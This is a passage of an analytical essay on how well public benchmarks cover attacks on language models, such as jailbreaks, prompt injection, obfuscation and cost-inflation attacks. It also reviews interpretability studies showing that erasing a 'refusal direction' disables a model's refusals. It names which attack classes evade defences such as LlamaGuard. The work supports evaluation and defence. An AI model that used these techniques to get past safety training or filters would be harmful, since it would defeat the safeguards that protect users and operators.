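For language models, the debate about coverage has mostly been about tests. A benchmark is a standard set of test cases, and developers often report how well a model or a defence does on one. A good score is only weak evidence of how well the model or defence handles attacks that the benchmark leaves out.

Iyer and colleagues audited this in May 2026. They used a language model to find 6,366 mentions of attacks in 932 papers, then merged duplicates to get 2,521 distinct attacks. The merging was laborious because researchers don't use consistent names. GCG, the best-known automated search for a meaningless string that makes a model comply, appeared under 29 names in 376 papers. Without the merging, GCG could have been counted as 29 attacks, and a benchmark that included it under a few of those names would have seemed broader than it was.

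They sorted the attacks into the 507 categories of their taxonomy and placed the categories in a grid. The four rows are the attacker's goals, and the six columns are the kinds of defence the attack gets around. They then marked the cells that three major benchmarks test. HarmBench uses 18 attack methods to try to get harmful answers out of a model. InjecAgent and AgentDojo plant instructions in material that an AI agent reads.

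| Attacker's target | Direct instructions | Persuasion | Obfuscation | Images, audio and video | Indirect injection | Model internals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety training | HarmBench (partly) | HarmBench | HarmBench | HarmBench (partly) | – | – |
| Systems and tools | – | – | – | – | InjecAgent, AgentDojo | – |
| Private information | – | – | – | – | InjecAgent, AgentDojo | – |
| Availability of the service | – | – | – | – | – | – |

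The benchmarks fill at most six of the 24 cells (25%), or only four if partial coverage doesn't count. Three more benchmarks added no new cells. Among the three main benchmarks, InjecAgent and AgentDojo fill exactly the same two cells, and only HarmBench has no overlap with the others, although Iyer and colleagues write that none of the three overlap.

The 25% figure depends on counting cells. The same benchmarks reach three of the four rows (75%) and five of the six columns (83%), and about 80% of the taxonomy's categories fall in a cell that at least one benchmark tests. Iyer and colleagues also report the 80% figure but prefer 25%, because counting categories gives the most weight to whatever researchers have studied most. That objection is fair, and 80% is misleading for another reason. HarmBench has 18 attack methods and its four cells contain 364 categories, so most of those categories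 can't have had their own test.

Counting cells is also arbitrary, since the 24 cells may not matter equally. The number of categories depends partly on the researchers' choices. They added 106 categories for attacks that no paper in their collection mentioned, while 60 others each include ten or more distinct techniques. The largest, for altered images, contains 126. The researchers also estimate that nearly a fifth of newly reported attacks extend the taxonomy.

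The empty bottom row is the audit's best finding because it stays empty however one divides the grid. No benchmark tests attacks that make a service slow, expensive or useless. One such attack that the researchers describe, OverThink, makes models produce up to 46 times as many reasoning tokens while still giving the correct answer. A benchmark that checks only the answer would miss this attack, even though it raises the operator's bill. To detect it, benchmarks would need to measure cost and delay, which current ones don't do. The audit covers only public benchmarks, so companies may have private tests that fill some of the gaps.

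An empty cell can also result from how the taxonomy was built. Iyer and colleagues have no category for stealing information through indirect injection, even though EchoLeak did this and InjecAgent and AgentDojo both test for it. Iyer and colleagues attribute the gap to limitations of their collection of papers. Someone who read the grid without knowing about EchoLeak might conclude that such attacks didn't exist.

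### What the benchmarks leave out

Damianakis and Psounis asked a similar question about prompt injection alone, using PIAtlas's six classes of construction. They counted a class as covered if it included at least 5% of a benchmark's templates. By that standard, four benchmarks commonly used to evaluate agent defences each cover two to four classes. The table gives the percentage of templates in each class except Instruction Manipulation, which nearly all templates contain.

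| Source | Templates | Structural Spoofing | Obfuscation | Social Engineering | Scenario Framing | Output Coercion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent Security Bench | 2,000 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| InjecAgent | 105 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| AgentDojo | 36 | 94 | 8 | 89 | 0 | 0 |
| AgentDyn | 11 | 82 | 9 | 64 | 0 | 0 |
| All 13 benchmarks | 4,663 | 35 | 5 | 29 | 14 | 8 |
| LLMail-Inject (sample) | 4,000 | 76 | 69 | 67 | 4 | 12 |

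A benchmark's size is a poor indicator of how many attack classes it covers. Agent Security Bench has 2,000 templates but covers only two of the six classes, while a collection of 20 templates from one of the earliest papers on indirect injection covers all six. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026), which compares benchmarks using a different taxonomy, also finds that large benchmarks can concentrate on a narrow range of attacks.

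In the LLMail-Inject competition, people could change their attacks when the email assistant's defences stopped them. Obfuscation appeared in 69% of their templates, against 5% in the benchmarks. They also used Structural Spoofing and Social Engineering more than twice as often as the benchmarks did. A defence that did well on the benchmarks would therefore have been tested on few attacks like the ones these people mostly sent.

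The 5% slightly understates how much the other benchmarks use obfuscation, because Agent Security Bench supplies over two fifths of the templates and has almost none. Without Agent Security Bench, the figure is about 9%, which is still far below 69%.

The comparison doesn't establish why the attackers chose these constructions, because it pools different scenarios and levels of defence and has no control group of people attacking an undefended assistant. The defences plausibly pushed attackers towards disguise, since a classifier that recognises plain commands gives people a reason to stop writing them, but the competitors may have preferred disguise from the start. Most submissions failed, so the figures show what people tried rather than what worked. Damianakis and Psounis say that the finding rests on one competition and needs repeating on others.

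Their preliminary experiments support the broader point. They kept AgentDojo's tasks and the attacker's goals but used a program to rewrite the injections and refine them against each model. The program succeeded at least once on a high share of the tasks, against models including GPT-6 Sol, though the detailed results are still to come. The fixed wording of the benchmark's injections had made the models look safer than they were.

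### The weakest class

There is a simple mathematical reason to cover more classes. Let R(c) be a system's resistance to attacks of class c, for instance the share of them that it withstands. An attacker who can choose will use the class with the lowest R. *AutoPI* (2026), which describes a system for automated attacks on agents, points out that an evaluation of only some classes can't give a lower minimum than an evaluation of all of them:

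min R(c) over the tested classes ≥ min R(c) over all classes

Suppose an assistant resists 95% of plain commands, 90% of fake system messages and 40% of disguised instructions. An evaluation that leaves out disguised instructions will give a worst-case resistance of 90%, even though an attacker who uses them succeeds 60% of the time. An evaluation overstates worst-case resistance unless it includes the category the assistant resists least.

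Covering more classes also seems to help when developers train a model to resist attacks. *AutoPI* cites research on jailbreaks in which training on a wider range of attack skills made models more resistant to unseen attacks, even with the same number of training examples. This is the most direct evidence that broader coverage can improve protection as well as measure it. But broader coverage doesn't guarantee protection. Developers trained a defence called SecAlign on two simple kinds of attack and reported that it resisted stronger ones it hadn't seen, but adaptive attackers later broke its successor.

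The inequality also applies within a class. A tester who tries ten disguised instructions learns the model's lowest resistance to those ten, which can't be lower than its lowest resistance to all disguised instructions and may be much higher. For example, a model could withstand ten simple ciphers but fail when the same request is written in an uncommon language, and PIAtlas would put all eleven attacks under Obfuscation. An evaluation that covers all six classes can therefore overstate a model's resistance for the same reason as one that covers two.

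The problem is worse for combinations of attacks, because a benchmark might include personas and ciphers but never test them together. *The Devil is in the Context* found that benchmarks cover only a restricted part of the possible pairs of attack properties, even when each property appears somewhere. This gap matters because combined tricks can work where single ones fail, as Shida and colleagues found with gpt-oss-20b.

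Six classes allow 63 combinations, which would be manageable, and Damianakis and Psounis think the useful number is even smaller. In the benchmarks, 77% of templates use only one or two classes, and a few pairs account for most of the combinations. But these figures reflect what benchmark makers chose to write. An attacker who knew which pairs the benchmarks contained could use a different pair.

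### Can anyone count the implementations?

MITRE's remedy for conventional attacks depends on a list of implementations short enough to check. Such a list may not be possible for the wording of attacks on language models. A coverage figure would not be very informative if every rewording counted as a new implementation, because it would always be practically zero. Counting only the class of construction wouldn't help much, because a tester could then reach 100% with six prompts.

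Counting only the rewordings that change how the model or its safeguards respond would exclude most trivial variations, but it would also make the list depend on the system being attacked. A catalogue of ways to create a scheduled task is useful to everyone who runs Windows, but a fake system message may work on one model and fail on another, as Damianakis and Psounis note. A catalogue of wordings would therefore need a separate version for each model, and perhaps a new one after each round of training.

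PIAtlas's 131 sub-techniques are the closest thing to a general list of implementations. Measuring coverage against them would be much better than measuring it against the six classes, because a tester would at least have to try ciphers as well as misspellings. But Damianakis and Psounis offer them as illustrations of each technique and don't claim that they are complete. No one has shown, either, that a model that resists one example of a sub-technique will resist the next.

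Damianakis and Psounis's experiment gave little support across benchmarks to their conjecture that successful attacks cluster by how they are constructed. If attacks did cluster this way, a few from each cluster could represent the rest, so the number of wordings wouldn't matter much.

For now, a defender can estimate what share of wordings a safeguard stops by testing it on a sample. The estimate is good for attacks that resemble the sample, but an adaptive attacker will try not to resemble it, and he usually gets more than one attempt. If a safeguard stops 99% of an attacker's wordings and he tries 300, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%, assuming the attempts are independent. Repetition helps the attacker here because he needs only one success, whereas in the bank example it helped the defender because an intruder had to get through all six steps unnoticed.

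Some parts of an attack on a language model can be counted, though. Microsoft's link filter failed to stop EchoLeak because it missed a less common way of writing a link. Copilot's formatting language has a fixed grammar with a small number of ways to write one, so a developer could have listed them and tested the filter on each. Those tests would have shown that the filter covered only one of two link formats, an alarming gap but an easy one to fix. Much of what an agent does on a computer after an injection succeeds, such as opening files and sending requests, can be listed in the same way. Implementation coverage should work about as well there as it does for human intruders. By contrast, no one could have listed every wording that the email classifier might need to catch.

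### Reading a coverage figure

A category is covered if somebody has tested, or can detect, at least one attack in it, but it is protected only if every attack in it fails. If attacks can be worded in endless ways, no number of examples can prove protection. We therefore learn more from finding that a category isn't covered than from finding that it is. If nobody has tested a model against disguised instructions, there is no test evidence that it resists them, whatever its other scores.

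An uncovered category doesn't always call for action. A company whose assistant accepts only text needn't worry about attacks hidden in images, and no product on an office computer can detect an attacker at home researching the company's staff. Still, someone has to consider the category to decide that, which is worthwhile in itself.

Categories marked as covered need more suspicion. Agent-SafetyBench appears to be among the broadest sources of prompt injections because its 24 templates cover all six of PIAtlas's classes, but 20 of them are jailbreaks aimed at the model's safety training, and the four real injections are all in one class, Instruction Manipulation. AgentDojo counts as covering Obfuscation because of about three templates, all of which write the attacker's request as data for a software tool, so a model that withstood them might still obey a message in cipher.

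Damianakis and Psounis recommend that every benchmark report which classes it contains, include several distinct templates for each, and add attacks from people who could adapt to a live defence. *AutoPI* recommends reporting coverage next to the attack success rate. These are good rules. Adding adaptive attackers is probably the most valuable, because only they test wordings the evaluator didn't think of. It would also help to publish the number of distinct attempts in each class, so that readers could tell whether a defence had withstood one template or a month of determined attack.

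## Do members of a category share a cause and a remedy?

A category of attacks helps with protection only if what we learn from the tested attacks also applies to the untested ones. This is Goodman's question about projectibility, and researchers have now run enough experiments to start answering it. If a category marks a real division, its members should look alike inside the model, and a defence developed on some of them should work on the others but less well on attacks outside the category.

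| Does the defence work on new members? | Does it work outside the category? | What this suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Less well | The category marks a real division |
| Yes | Equally well | The attacks have something in common, but the category is too narrow to capture it |
| Only on some | Either | The category combines different things, as "jade" does |

Even a shared remedy doesn't prove a shared cause. Paracetamol brings down a fever whether the patient has flu or malaria, and anything that makes a model refuse more often will stop many jailbreaks, whatever made them work. Looking inside the model therefore also helps in identifying causes.

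### One direction or several

One can picture a model's activations at any moment as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. Researchers look for directions in this space that correspond to something the model does. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for one that controls refusal. They ran each model on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and subtracted one average from the other:

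r = (average activation on harmful instructions) − (average activation on harmless instructions)

This gave them one candidate for each layer of the model and each of several positions in the text, and they kept the candidate that controlled refusal best. They could then add r to the model's activations or erase it. Erasing it means removing the part of every activation x that points along r, which, if r has length 1, leaves

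x′ = x − (r · x) r

In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, erasing this one direction largely disabled refusal, and adding it made the models refuse harmless requests. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the benefits of yoga because yoga could be dangerous.

If refusal depended on a single direction, every jailbreak might work by suppressing it, and finer categories would then be of little use to a developer. Arditi and colleagues found some support for this in the suffix attack, which interfered with the refusal direction. But their main experiment shows only that erasing the direction is one way to stop a model from refusing, not that every jailbreak works this way.

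A single direction now looks too simple, though researchers still use the method on newer models, such as Qwen3-8B in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026). In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025), Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues used a search instead of averaging. They started from a random direction and adjusted it until erasing it made the model answer harmful requests and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. In Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, they found regions spanned by up to five perpendicular directions, in which every direction controlled refusal.

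Perpendicular directions may still belong to one mechanism, because erasing one early in the model can weaken another in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this happen, so they adopted a stricter standard, under which two directions are independent only if erasing either one leaves the other as strong as before at every layer. They found several directions that roughly met this standard. In Gemma 2 2B, erasing four or more of them together jailbroke the model more often than erasing the direction found by averaging. They also found suffixes that suppressed one of the independent directions and jailbroke the model 36% of the time, so an attacker can reach at least that one through the prompt.

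Different jailbreaks could therefore have different causes, but the experiment didn't compare families of jailbreak, so it doesn't show that they do. Wollschläger and colleagues acknowledge that they trained all the directions towards the same target answers, which may have hidden more distinct mechanisms.

In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) collected 11 kinds of refusal, from declining to help with a crime to saying that a question is too vague to answer. They calculated a direction for each kind in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. On a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular, most pairs of directions in Gemma 2 9B scored between 0.4 and 0.6. Adding almost any of the directions made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests, though the style of refusal varied. The effects of erasing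 them were much less uniform. The table gives the share of refused harmful requests that a model stopped refusing after erasure.

| Model | After erasing one kind's direction | After erasing a direction built from all 11 kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0–14% | 81% |
| Llama 3 8B | 14–39% | 70% |
| Qwen 7B | 1–74% | 87% |

Similarly, any one of several alarms in a house can wake the household, but a burglar has to silence them all. Joad and colleagues also broke the activations down into simpler features, and found a small set shared by all 11 kinds and a larger set specific to one or a few.

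Joad and colleagues' categories describe what a model declines to do rather than how people attack it, so their result best fits a taxonomy based on dispositions. Refusal looks like one disposition with a common core and many manifestations, much as Ryle would have expected. They don't assume that the same holds for much larger models.

### Do different jailbreaks work in the same way?

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, compared 25 types of jailbreak, mostly from Wei and colleagues, on four chat models. For each type that worked well, they calculated a "jailbreak vector", the average change in the model's activations when they added the jailbreak to a request. They then subtracted each vector from the model's activations while it answered successful jailbreaks of every type. If two types work in the same way, subtracting the vector for one should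 also make the other fail.

The subtraction worked surprisingly well. Every jailbreak in the test had succeeded before it. Afterward, between 0% and 14% still succeeded on average, depending on the vector and the model, compared with 57% to 71% after subtracting a random vector of the same size. The vector from the suffix attack stopped every jailbreak in all three models for which the researchers built such a vector, although the strings it came from mean nothing to a human reader.

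The effect held across competing objectives and mismatched generalization, which counts against treating Wei and colleagues' two failure modes as separate causes. It counts equally against finer categories based on how attacks are constructed. However, Ball and colleagues left out Base64 and ROT13, the clearest examples of mismatched generalization. They also put the suffix attack in that category, while other researchers attribute it to competing objectives. The vectors may also work on jailbreaks that don't share a cause. Joad and colleagues' results suggest that pushing a model's activations in any of several directions can make it refuse, so it is less surprising that vectors from very different jailbreaks all restored refusal.

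Ball and colleagues also looked for the shared cause, which they suspected was that jailbreaks make a request register as less harmful inside the model. Most successful jailbreaks weakened the direction for harmfulness, though much less in MPT 7B, one of the four models. But the size of the effect didn't match the success rate. In Qwen 14B, a prompt casting the model as an "evil confidant" weakened the direction relatively little and still succeeded 97% of the time.

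Later work by Zhao and colleagues, summarised in *Minionese* (2026), found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, and that a jailbroken model may still represent a request as harmful. A jailbreak could therefore hide the harm or block the refusal, and a developer would want to know which. The attack's category might not tell them, because mismatched generalization does not necessarily mean hiding the harm, with blocking the refusal left to competing objectives. Ball and colleagues point out that mismatched generalization could also mean that the model recognises a harmful request in an unfamiliar form but fails to refuse it.

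Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion to Ball and colleagues. They tested five open models with 10,800 jailbreak attempts, made by applying 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to use a model's activations before it had written anything to predict whether an attack would succeed. For attack methods seen in training, the probes were right at least 70% of the time for every model and over 80% of the time for three of them, compared with 50% for guessing.

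Next, they trained new probes, leaving out each of the ten most successful methods in turn. Accuracy on the omitted method was typically below 70% and often worse than guessing. A probe that does worse than guessing has probably learned signs of success that are misleading for the omitted method.

This result favours very narrow categories, close to one per attack method. The exception was a Mistral model, where the probes transferred well and which, Kirch and colleagues note, had no explicit safety fine-tuning. Perhaps the differences between attacks matter mainly when there is safety training to get around, which would fit the failure-mode view. Alternatively, the Mistral probes may have transferred better because they were trained on more varied successes, since the median attack method succeeded 26% of the time on Mistral and only 2% to 10% of the time on the other models. Kirch and colleagues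 also warn that jailbreaks may share features their probes were too simple to detect.

Both studies could be right if different jailbreaks produce the same result, the absence of a refusal, in different ways. The probes would then have detected those differences, while subtracting a jailbreak vector acted on the shared result. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks*, found a similar pattern. Successful prompts from different attack methods form separate clusters in an early layer, but in a deep layer they all occupy one region, well away from harmless prompts. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) also reports a clear separation between jailbreaks and harmless prompts.

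*TERM* (2026) examined Llama 3.1 8B during the first few steps of writing an answer. Some families of jailbreak clustered, while others overlapped with each other or with harmless prompts, and no single region contained all the families. The paper treats its plots as qualitative, which is appropriate because projecting thousands of dimensions into two distorts the distances between points.

Clusters by attack method also support a taxonomy less than they seem to. Prompts from one attack program often share a template, so they are likely to cluster for the same reason that PIAtlas's attack texts clustered by benchmark. To support a broad class such as Obfuscation, prompts from different programs would have to cluster together.

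### Learning from a few examples

A more practical test of a category is whether a defence against some of its members also blocks others. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) assumed that new jailbreaks will always appear and tested how well a defender could block a strategy after seeing it once. They used six strategies and withheld an altered version of each from the defence. For the cipher strategy, the defence was given requests in a Caesar cipher, which shifts each letter along the alphabet, or in the numerical codes that computers use for characters, and was then tested on requests in Morse code.

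The best defence started from one successful attack per strategy. A language model wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each attack, and the researchers trained an input filter on the imitations and some harmless prompts. Averaged over GPT-4o and two small open models, the filter reduced the success rate of the original strategies by 99.6% and that of the altered versions by 93.6%. In the combined tests, about 12% of attacks succeeded when the filter was trained without imitations, compared with 1.3% when it was trained with the full 1,000 per attack.

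Peng and colleagues also tried a filter that matched character patterns. It did well against the original strategies, but its performance fell much more on the altered versions. The attacks within a strategy therefore seem to share something that is more abstract than their wording and that a trained filter can detect.

This is the best evidence that a category of attacks on language models can be projectible. It favours sorting attacks by how they are constructed, but into finer categories than PIAtlas's Obfuscation, which is much broader than a single cipher strategy. However, all six strategies were in the training data, so the experiment can't show whether the filter would have done as well against a seventh.

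Some of the altered versions weren't entirely new to the filter either. The altered version of a strategy called PAIR translated words, misspelt sensitive ones and inserted random characters. Another of the six strategies, ReNeLLM, uses the same tricks, so the filter's ReNeLLM examples may already have contained them. If so, part of the filter's success came from applying what it learned from one strategy to another, which would be evidence against the boundaries between them.

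### Leaving out a whole family

A stricter design leaves an entire category out of training. *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025) did this with one type of jailbreak at a time. The more distinct a jailbreak's strategy, the less likely the classifier was to detect it. We would expect this if the types reflected real differences, although unequal amounts of training data explain part of the variation.

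*Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) reports a very different result for four families of attack that try to make a model reveal its system prompt. A detector trained on three of the families caught, on average, 99.98% of attacks from the fourth, with no false alarms. The boundaries between the families evidently didn't affect detection. All four share the same attacker's goal, so the result favours a broader category like those in ATLAS or NIST's taxonomy.

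Such a high score deserves some suspicion. If the harmless prompts and the attacks came from sources with noticeably different styles, a detector could do well by learning to tell the sources apart. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) guards against a similar problem when evaluating detectors of attacks on AI agents. It leaves each of seven attack families, based on OWASP's categories, out of training in turn, along with harmless sessions from the computers involved in those attacks, so that a detector can't benefit from having already seen those computers.

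Some detectors don't use attack categories. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) describes a detector that was trained without data from particular attacks, for models that read both images and text. Its average score across five attacks was between 0.97 and 0.98 on each of three models, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means ranking every attack as more suspicious than every harmless input. If detectors like this also work for text, a company could block many attacks without a taxonomy, but it would still need to know the cause of an attack to repair the model.

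### Thirteen attacks and five defences

Xu and colleagues compared defences across a wider range of attacks. They sorted jailbreaks into seven classes, mostly by how the attacker produces the prompt, which makes their scheme closest to sorting by technique. They then tested five defences against 13 attacks on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. Their measure is the share of an attack's original success that a defence removes:

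defence success = (attack success before − attack success after) / attack success before

The table gives results for two of the defences against the four classes with more than one attack. LlamaGuard is a classifier that screens the text of a prompt. Hidden State Guard screens prompts using a language model's activations. Each cell gives the result for Mistral and then for Llama.

| Class | Attack | LlamaGuard | Hidden State Guard |
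|---|---|---|---|
| Small edits to the text | BON | 98%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| | Flip | 96%, 95% | 100%, 100% |
| Written by another language model | PAIR | 25%, 0% | 96%, 97% |
| | AutoDAN-Turbo | 31%, 0% | 99%, 100% |
| Human-designed strategies | CodeAttacker | 96%, 93% | 100%, 100% |
| | ReNeLLM | 59%, 27% | 99%, 100% |
| | DrAttack | 56%, 67% | 100%, 100% |
| | PAP | 33%, 36% | 100%, 100% |
| Weak spots of particular models | CipherChat | 90%, 22% | 100%, 100% |
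| | Multijail | 87%, 72% | 20%, 49% |

LlamaGuard stopped nearly all the attacks that edit the text and missed most of those written by another language model, presumably because the model-written attacks read like ordinary prose. Testing one attack from either class would have predicted LlamaGuard's results on the rest of that class fairly well. The class of human-designed strategies is much less informative, since its results on Mistral range from 33% to 96%.

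CipherChat writes harmful requests in a cipher, and Multijail translates them into other languages. Xu and colleagues put them in the same class. Wei and colleagues treat both ciphers and translation as mismatched generalization, and PIAtlas treats both as Obfuscation. Yet Hidden State Guard stopped every cipher attack and fewer than half of the translated ones. A developer who tested it only on ciphers and assumed it would work as well on the rest of the category would have greatly overestimated it. The results may differ because a cipher looks unlike anything ordinary users send, while a harmful question in another language looks much like a harmless one.

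Across all five defences, and averaged over both models, the defence success rates for two attacks in the same class differ by 23 percentage points, compared with 29 for attacks in different classes. This six-point gap suggests that knowing an attack's class helps a little in predicting how well a defence will work against it, but the gap could easily be chance because there are only nine same-class pairs.

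Training a model to refuse also works unevenly against attacks within a class. DrAttack succeeded 3% of the time against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, while ReNeLLM succeeded 80% of the time, although both are classed as human-designed strategies.

Sometimes a defence's success depended more on the model than on the attack. Adding safety reminders to the system prompt removed 1% of BON's success on Mistral and all of it on Llama. Xu and colleagues think this is because Mistral's safety training is weaker. Their explanation supports sorting attacks by what failed in safety training, because a reminder can only help a model that has already learned the behaviour.

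The set of attacks that Hidden State Guard stops doesn't match any of the classes well. It cut the success rate of 11 of the 13 attacks by at least 96% on both models, whatever their class, but failed on Multijail and on an attack spread over several messages. It seems to detect something broader than most of the classes but not common to all jailbreaks. High success rates against known attacks are also weak evidence that a defence will stop a determined attacker. Peng and colleagues note that people have publicly broken even state-of-the-art defences within hours of their release.

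### Why the results conflict

The results of these experiments differ partly because "type of attack" means different things in them. For Ball and colleagues it is usually a single prompt template, for Xu and colleagues it is a program that can write many different prompts, and in the study of prompt leakage it is a family of attacks with one goal. It is much easier for a defence to transfer between two role-play templates than from role play to ciphers.

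Researchers also count success differently. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compares six widely used methods of deciding whether a jailbreak worked, and notes that one may reject a response that another accepts. The choice of method could change which attacks seem alike. For example, encoded requests often get poor answers, which a strict judge may count as failures and a lenient one as successes. Kirch and colleagues found that their judge largely agreed with a second one, with a correlation of 0.82, but their study and Ball and colleagues' used different judges.

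Another difficulty is that most studies of models' internals used open models with fewer than 15 billion parameters, and the four that Ball and colleagues studied are now very old. Size may matter, because Wollschläger and colleagues found that larger Qwen models seemed to support more dimensions of refusal. If that trend continues, the strongest current models may give attackers more separate ways to prevent a refusal, and results from small models will understate the number of causes.

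The categories that have worked best so far, such as shallow safety training and the persona features behind emergent misalignment, started from a cause. This supports sorting by failure mode and by disposition, provided the categories are as specific as "shallow safety training" and not as broad as "mismatched generalization".

Almost all of this evidence is about jailbreaks. It hardly covers sorting by weakness, because the remedies CWE suggests mostly act on the software around the model. Researchers could apply the full test to PIAtlas's classes of prompt injection, but none of these experiments did. A researcher could train a defence on some of the techniques in one class, then compare how well it stops the remaining techniques in that class with how well it stops techniques in the other five classes.
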